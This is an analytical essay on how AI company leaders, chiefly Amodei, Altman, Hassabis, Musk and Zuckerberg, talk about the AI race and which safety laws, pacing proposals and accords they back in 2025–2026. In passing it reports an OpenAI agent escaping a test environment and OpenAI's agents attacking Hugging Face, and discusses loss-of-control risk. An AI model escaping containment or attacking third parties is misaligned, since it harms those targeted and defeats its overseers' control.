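The complaint is wrong about Hassabis and Amodei, and about OpenAI in its early years. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The complaint fits Zuckerberg much better, and it fits Altman in the years when he mostly described a contest with authoritarian governments.

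AI leaders find the race with China easier to talk about than competition among American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations promised a discussion of US leadership in "an era of strategic competition" in its program for *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), held that March. Fear of China is a reason to go faster, which appeals to officials who decide on chip exports and data centers, while fear of competition at home is a reason to slow down. A speaker who refers only to "the race", without saying which one, can sound worried about safety while arguing for speed.

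### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Amodei (2026) explains that a "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible, then letting market pressure spread them. It doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a good practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

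There is some evidence that competition can encourage AI companies to adopt safety policies. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to its models' dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. But pressure from rivals can also weaken a policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, partly because competitors were pressing ahead.

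Critics object that a company can lead this race only by building models as strong as anyone's, which forces its rivals to hurry. Amodei largely concedes the point. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In 2022, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, partly to avoid setting off a race, but OpenAI set one off that November by releasing ChatGPT. This supports Amodei's view that one company's restraint gains little time, though it also shows how much a single popular release can speed up everyone else.

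Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. Nobody can check whether the strategy has been justified overall, because that would require a comparison with a world in which Anthropic never existed. The safety practices are visible, but the extra speed of AI development is much harder to attribute to any one company, so it is easy to leave out when judging the strategy.

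### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he didn't call it fake. He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build this kind of AI.

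Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with him about the danger and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger also thought Anthropic was trying its best. Stanciuc calls the situation a trap because everyone involved seems to believe in the risk and nobody believes they can stop alone.

The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that both companies were preparing to sell shares. Skeptics have long suspected that such warnings are meant to make the products seem all-powerful, but Coxon insisted that his wasn't a "marketing stunt". Resigning gave him less reason to exaggerate on Anthropic's behalf, though it doesn't make his forecast right. Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo's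 blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay published on September 12. He gives two reasons for changing his mind: recursive self-improvement, which he says companies should pursue "very carefully, if at all", and the Hugging Face incident. He doesn't include competition, though earlier in the essay he describes it as a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" that makes the other risks worse.

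He proposes three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier AI company gives a team from an outside group such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess how the company trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Coordination among democratic countries. Frontier companies in these countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes an agreement difficult.
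3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. For the third step, Amodei thinks the easiest global agreement would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A deal to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

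Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies. Evaluators would let rivals see whether a company was keeping to an agreement, which the companies in the example need if they fear a catastrophe as well as lost sales. The slowdown itself would come from the limits in the other two steps, which depend on other people. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh takes this as an acknowledgment that safety concerns conflict with commercial and geopolitical competition.

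Amodei says companies can pace AI development without halting model training or technical progress. They would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He also writes that if democracies alone slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. His hope of gaining an extra year or two therefore depends on the lead being at least that long, or on China slowing down as well.

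Amodei's case against a pause in 2023, that the models were still too weak to be worth studying, is a reasonable argument about laboratory work but a weaker one about institutions. He writes that pacing would also give society more time for public deliberation, and a pause in 2023 would have done the same. Governments could have used the time to work out who inspects AI companies and whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down, both of which were still unsettled when he wrote.

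### How the other four replied

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, timed the replies from three of the other leaders:

- Musk, about an hour later: "Dario is right."
- Altman, at 12:30 p.m.: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."
- Hassabis, at 7 p.m.: the essay "points towards the right path forward", although "the details need working through".

Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 letter. His September reply was new mainly because he now runs a company that a slowdown would affect. Altman went furthest in practical terms. ABC News reports that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too.

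In the days before the essay appeared, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and could coordinate with other labs, though it wasn't clear they would all agree. The day before it appeared, Fortune asked him why he didn't meet with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a plan. "I think that will happen," he said, according to Oreskovic, and said the industry couldn't let "egos or incentives for profit or anything else get in the way".

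Zuckerberg declined to join calls for a coordinated approach. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote on September 15 that each company already has good reason to go no faster than is safe and can act on its own. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, and that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He also wanted companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement.

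Zuckerberg in effect rejects the idea that a company that takes its time loses, because he thinks careless products fail. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as writing, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them." He also pointed to companies' legal liability for harm. Both incentives work well for ordinary defects, but they work badly when the victim isn't a customer, as Hugging Face wasn't in this respect, or when the damage is larger than the company could ever pay for. The delay to Muse showed real restraint, but delaying one product for a few months is a much smaller sacrifice than letting rivals build better models for a year or two.

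Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (September 26, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg again said companies can pause on their own if they have safety concerns. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the competing companies, takes a similar view. At a conference on September 15, he said a company should pause if its product isn't safe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

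Amodei told the same conference that even if AI stopped improving, companies were using perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the value it could already provide. If he is right, a slowdown that every AI company joined would cost the industry less than it might seem. But a company that slowed alone could still lose customers to a rival with a better model.

### What leaders leave out about their own companies

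Leaders now admit that competition is dangerous, but they mostly describe it as an outside pressure on their companies. None of the five appears to have said that a particular model launch or funding round at his own company made the race worse.

Altman told Shontell that selling OpenAI shares to the public in 2026 would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns, and put it off until 2027. According to Berkowitz, he reasoned that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. That implies that public shareholders could interfere with that work, and the delay is costly for a company that needs enormous amounts of money. Altman also said he would have no trouble standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development.

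He has said much less about OpenAI's releases. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new Gemini model, he declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and told them to put other projects aside to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra nine days before he endorsed pacing. Neither decision proves that OpenAI cut corners, but the memo shows that a rival's launch directly changed what the company worked on.

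Amodei's admission that being ahead speeds up the field is broader, since it covers everything Anthropic builds, but he didn't extend it to the share sale. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and promoting a $30 trillion potential market while its chief executive called for restraint. Karpf (2026) says more bluntly in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is "*not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO*". The company went ahead with the IPO in November. A delay wouldn't necessarily have slowed its research, but new shareholders expect growth, and the money buys computing power. Amodei could fairly answer that a poorer Anthropic would have less influence over everyone else, but that answer would justify almost any amount of fundraising.

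On the night the essay came out, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

The leaders' answers to that challenge differ. Amodei will accept evaluators whatever others do, but he wants coordinated limits on speed and treats China's progress as a constraint. He wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for a law before addressing safety, and that the shift would have drawbacks but be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He hasn't said how far behind a rival he would let OpenAI fall. Hassabis has so far supported only a coordinated slowdown. Musk's three words don't address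 the question, and Zuckerberg's position means Meta would set its own pace whatever the others agreed.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to improve products more slowly closely resembles one. Customers could end up paying the same subscription for a worse model than they would have had under competition. A lawsuit made roughly this argument within days, claiming that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements don't prove an agreement, but Altman's remark about "private discussions" could hurt the defense.

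The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request a ruse.

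I don't think asking for both a law and an antitrust exemption is inconsistent. If a law set the same limit for every company, they wouldn't need an agreement, but Congress may take years to pass such a law, and an exemption could let companies agree on limits until then. The suspicion is still reasonable, because a broad exemption could let the largest companies coordinate on much more than safety.

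AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of the safety coordination they propose. Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Shared tests and incident reports are probably the easiest measures to defend, while a joint schedule for releasing models, which would do the most to slow the race, would be the hardest.

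### What followed

On September 29, President Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House to sign a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which limits the speed of AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

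Altman's tone had shifted again by early October. He said the world would have to accept some "bad things" done with AI in return for its benefits, but not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). The two statements are compatible, but the second leaves open who decides when a risk is catastrophic.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents and outlined legislation that would include limits on speed. He also repeated that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

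## How the risks executives stress match the laws they ask for

An executive's request for a law against a danger is better evidence of concern than a speech about it, provided the law would burden the executive's own company. If an executive often speaks about a risk but never asks lawmakers to address it, there is some reason to doubt their concern. That doubt can be unfair, since Hassabis, for example, doesn't run Google's lobbying.

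### Positions before 2026

In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. Anthropic's requests fit Amodei's warnings well. The company asked the government to test whether models could help people build biological weapons or hack computers, tighten controls on chip exports and strengthen security at AI labs.

OpenAI wrote largely about competition with China. It asked for preemption, a federal law that bars states from making their own rules on the same matter, and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. It also wanted to keep training models on copyrighted material, and it did not ask for a binding safety rule.

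Google also wanted preemption. It argued that developers often can't see or control how customers use a model, and so shouldn't be responsible for misuse. Google was therefore asking for less responsibility for one of the two dangers that Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, talks about most. Meta defended open weights as a way to stay ahead of China, which is close to what Zuckerberg had written in 2024.

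State bills were a harder test because they could become law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue over disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which ended up similar to SB 53.

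The table also includes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A blank cell means there is too little evidence to judge.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Guarded support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported it |
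| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Did not endorse | | Did not endorse | |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Supported | Supported once signed | | | |
| EU code (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed the safety chapter only |

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Seven months later, it asked the federal government for a voluntary arrangement.

Altman's position changed even more. In May 2023 he told senators that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have come to think the danger was smaller, since he said in July 2025 that loss of control felt very unlikely. But by then OpenAI also stood to lose much more business from a delay.

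Musk's support for SB 1047 fits his warnings about annihilation, and the bill would have imposed costs on xAI. In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it would force the state's views on Grok. The lawsuit fits Musk's theory that ideological training makes AI dangerous, but winning would remove a rule without addressing loss of control.

The companies also split on liability that spring. OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for some disasters, including ones that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. Developers would have qualified only if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI's support is hard to reconcile with Altman's warnings about bioweapons, because the bill would have limited liability for that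 kind of harm.

### What Anthropic asked for in June 2026

In "Policy on the AI Exponential", Amodei explained that Anthropic had until then asked mostly for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have forced companies to work on the wrong ones. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, and thought that rules of little value could easily take up 95 percent of a company's compliance work. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for the same reason.

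By June, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and his model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under his proposal:

- A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks.
- The government could block a release, or reverse it, if the tests found unacceptable risks in those areas. The law would include protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.
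- Developers would have to protect their model weights from theft, test their own security regularly and promptly report safety incidents.

The proposal covers most of the dangers Amodei stresses, and Anthropic would pay for compliance along with its rivals. A large company can absorb that cost more easily than a small one, so critics suspect that such rules protect incumbents. The computing threshold partly addresses this concern by exempting developers of smaller models.

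The laws Amodei requested to prevent a seizure of power would mainly restrict governments. He wanted to limit autonomous weapons and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk and analyzing it for surveillance. He also proposed giving anyone facing government legal action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. The only law he proposed for AI companies was the testing regime, which wouldn't stop a chief executive from gaining too much power.

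Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). That left open what Anthropic would count as rigorous.

### The leaked bill

On October 16, Politico published a draft of the law Anthropic wanted. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft's main test would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

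Amodei had written in June that the government should block models that fail "high standards of safety". The draft fell well short of his own analogy to aviation, where regulators don't wait until a crash is imminent to ground a plane.

The procedure for blocking a model was also demanding. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

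The draft let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they evaluated. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also have overridden three laws that Anthropic had supported and, by Amodei's account, helped pass: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Hashim found the draft better in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, then the main bill in the House of Representatives. The draft had good rules on company security and dealt with automated AI research and AI systems that escape containment. But it gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so Congress would have had to pass another law to keep up.

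Anthropic had a reason to want a court involved. The government had forced it to switch off two models in June, and the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. Amodei also lists democratic governments among the actors who might use AI to seize power, and an official who can block any model could use that power against companies that displease the president. That explains why the draft required a judge, but it doesn't explain why the judge had to weigh only one side's harm.

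Anthropic first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, then said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would accept. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after safety advocates objected, Stanciuc (2026) reported on October 20 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

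### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", with an outline of a much stronger law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh explains, and would have five parts:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess a frontier model whenever it begins training it or using it internally, as well as before release. It would disclose serious incidents and give the sensitive details to evaluators or regulators.
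2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block an internal training run as well as a release.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to accept them, much as banks accept on-site supervisors.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
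5. Pacing. A qualified agency would stop a company from training or deploying models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

Parekh describes the power to block a training run as close to a license to train. This power goes beyond Amodei's June proposal and addresses much of Alex Amadori's objection that checks before release come too late.

The fourth principle responds most directly to the danger that changed Amodei's mind in September. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new model could help build its successor in 20 days, a 75-day wait would lengthen each cycle from 20 days to 95, nearly five times as long. If building a successor took 300 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle by at most a quarter, and probably by less because staff could keep working with the older model. The rule therefore slows runaway progress much more than it slows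 gradual progress. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes to competitive and investor pressure.

For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Thresholds would also hurt chipmakers less, since a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips.

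Amodei also took a clearer position on state laws, writing that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This differs greatly from the October draft, though "most areas" still allows some preemption.

He also opposed any weakening of liability. He thinks a company that fails to take reasonable care should pay for the harm it causes, even if it has complied with every AI law. But he doesn't think liability is enough by itself, which puts him at odds with Zuckerberg, who cited legal liability as a reason companies can set their own pace.

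The essay fits his warnings better than anything else Anthropic has asked for, but it is an outline. As the October draft showed, much can change when Anthropic's lawyers and lobbyists turn an essay into a bill, so the revised bill will be better evidence of what the company wants.

### OpenAI's alternative

Altman and Brockman published their call for limits on superintelligence hours after Amodei's essay. They want AI labs to show they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

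They would measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

A model's perplexity is hard to dispute because anyone with the model and the same text can recompute it. It is less clear that perplexity measures danger. Hundreds of copies of a model working together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, have the same perplexity as one copy. Training a model to use tools can also make it far more capable without making it better at predicting text.

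| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| When a company must stop | Capability outruns safety and security | It can't show enough safeguards for the next threshold |
| Measure of capability | Thresholds applied by a qualified agency | Perplexity |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days | None |
| Who checks | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Not stated |
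| Who enforces | Government, which can block training or release | Not stated |

The two proposals address the same risk, but only Amodei specifies who would enforce his. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, and Pachocki had called for mandatory ones in an essay that month, so OpenAI's leaders don't object to government rules in principle. Altman and Brockman argue that careful labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind, but without inspection or penalties, the agreement they propose would give those labs little protection.

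In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. The pause is better evidence of concern about loss of control than the proposal is.

Altman asks for no law to address his other great fear, concentration of power. He and Brockman rely on competition to prevent it. Competition might keep any one company from dominating, but it doesn't stop three or four from dominating together.

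### Chips and open weights

Amodei asks for tighter export controls more consistently than any other leader, which fits his fear of an AI-powered Chinese autocracy. In his November essay, he backs three bills, according to Mowshowitz. The MATCH Act would push allies to adopt similar controls on chipmaking equipment, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to track where exported chips end up. Nvidia and its Chinese customers would bear most of the cost. Anthropic might benefit, because chips that Nvidia can't sell to China may go to American buyers.

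Google's record on open weights is less consistent. In July 2026 it signed the industry letter against restricting open models, the same month that Hassabis warned about their biological and nuclear dangers. His proposal for a new body to test frontier models matches his warning about misuse, but open models are the hardest to withdraw after a bad test result because anyone can download them.

Google has also not asked for anything like Amodei's speed limit. The day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Four months earlier, Hassabis had put control of self-improving systems on his list of dangers.

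### The bills before Congress

Congress has been slow to act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the June version of that draft. The bill introduced in July would have set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

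By December lawmakers had become much less willing to override the states. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which preempts stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
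- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's five principles, including his position on liability. It would also have covered what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The MONITOR Act resembles the licensing that Altman requested in 2023 and rejected in 2025. Endorsing either bill would reveal more about the executives' positions than another essay would, especially now that Democrats are about to take control of both houses. President Trump would still need to sign any bill.

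### The White House accord

Zuckerberg responded to the calls for slower development with a voluntary agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29, grew out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft. People familiar with the meeting told Politico that Zuckerberg was the accord's chief architect, though some said Huang and administration officials also helped shape it.

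The one-page accord asks AI labs for four layers of safety controls but sets no penalties or timeline. Six companies signed it. Microsoft and Amazon didn't, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were at the lunch where the executives agreed to it.

These terms closely match Zuckerberg's view that each company has good reason to control its own risks. They also place very little burden on Meta. The board oversight that the accord calls for is a particularly weak check at Meta, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

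Controls and audits can reduce misuse and loss of control if companies take them seriously. They don't help people who lose their jobs, and they don't prevent a company from using a well-behaved model to gain enormous power. The accord also doesn't address the race between companies. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and that the whole industry could agree to it. The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

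### Political spending

Most of the political money in AI has gone to people who want fewer state rules. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors a single national framework, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI supported the act once it passed, while Brockman was helping to fund the campaign against Bores.

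Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. He gave his own money, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI wants. But he co-wrote the November call for limits on superintelligence, and a network that fights state AI laws makes binding limits less likely.

Meta, whose leader says little about catastrophe, had committed $65 million by February 2026 to preventing regulation through its own committees, which back state candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. In June, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for his proposals on testing and job loss.

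Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump. Very little of that spending was about AI, so the figure mainly shows how much he could spend on AI safety laws if he made them a priority.

The AI committees' totals date from before most of the 2026 campaign, and the final totals are surely higher. In these early figures, Leading the Future raised more than six times as much as Anthropic gave, which is some evidence that the industry's political donations have reflected less concern about AI's risks than its speeches have.

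### Risk, rule and cost

The table pairs the main risks each leader stresses with the rules the leader or the company has requested. "Partial" means the request addresses the risk but lacks enforcement or conflicts with another position the company has taken.

| Leader | Risk stressed | Rule requested | Who would bear the cost | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Loss of control | Power to block training, and a speed limit on self-improvement | Anthropic and its closest rivals | Match |
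| Amodei | Bioweapons and cyberattacks | Mandatory testing and power to block release | Frontier AI companies | Match in the essays, partial in the October draft |
| Amodei | Seizure of power by governments | Limits on weapons and surveillance, and chip controls | Governments, data brokers and chipmakers | Match |
| Amodei | Seizure of power by AI companies | No law aimed at it | Nobody | Mismatch |
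| Amodei | Job loss | Wage insurance, tax breaks and possibly a basic income | Taxpayers, including AI companies | Match |
| Altman | Loss of control | Shared limits on superintelligence, with no enforcer | Labs that choose to comply | Partial |
| Altman | Concentration of power | No law aimed at it | Nobody | Mismatch |
| Hassabis | Misuse and loss of control | A body to test frontier models | Frontier AI companies | Partial, since Google sought less liability for misuse |
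| Hassabis | Competition | A coordinated slowdown, with no bill | All frontier AI companies | Partial |
| Musk | Annihilation | SB 1047, in 2024 | Developers of the largest models, including xAI | Match in 2024, little since |
| Zuckerberg | Control of AI by a few companies | Freedom to release open weights | People harmed by misuse of open models | Partial, since Meta now keeps some models closed |

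## Do company interests explain the emphasis?

AI leaders' warnings don't always match what they ask lawmakers to do, so many critics suspect that the warnings serve the companies. Some think the leaders are advertising their products, and others think they want rules that would burden their rivals. Leaders may also be saying what they believe, adjusting to their audience, or reacting to the latest incident. Each of these explanations predicts something different.

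| Explanation | Risks leaders should stress | Who should stress them most | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Ones that make a model sound powerful, such as hacking | Companies that sell access to models | Around launches and share sales |
| Burdening rivals | Ones whose remedies cost rivals more, such as misuse of open weights | Leading companies with closed models | When lawmakers are drafting bills or rivals are catching up |
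| Belief | The same ones for years, convenient or not | Whoever is worried, at any company | Steadily, with changes when the evidence changes |
| Audience | Ones the listeners already fear | Everyone | Whenever the venue or the government changes |
| Events | Ones that have just caused an incident | Everyone, including former skeptics | Within weeks of the incident |

Amodei can believe that AI endangers people and also win customers by saying so. That a warning serves a company's interests therefore doesn't prove by itself that those interests explain the warning.

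Comparing the companies gives some support to the idea that executives' warnings serve as advertising for their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell access to their models, and their leaders talk about catastrophe more than Zuckerberg does, whose company makes its money from ads. But people who were already worried about AI helped found all three of those companies, so sincere concern would produce the same pattern.

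### Where the explanations disagree

Altman has changed his tone twice. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that May he asked senators to license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he called government approval before release "disastrous", and two months later he said loss of control felt very unlikely. In September 2026 he put loss of control first and backed slower development.

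Altman's audience and OpenAI's interests best explain his change between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, ChatGPT had alarmed senators, and OpenAI was far enough ahead that a license requirement would have hindered its competitors more than it. By 2025, the Trump administration wanted fewer rules and OpenAI had stronger rivals. A change in belief is a weaker explanation, because models became much more capable in those two years and Altman doesn't seem to have pointed to any discovery that made them easier to control.

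Events explain his second change much better. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level for hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the same day that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause came more than three weeks before Altman told Fortune that OpenAI shouldn't push much further without progress on alignment. If his alarm had been mainly a sales message, he would probably have voiced it before the company slowed down.

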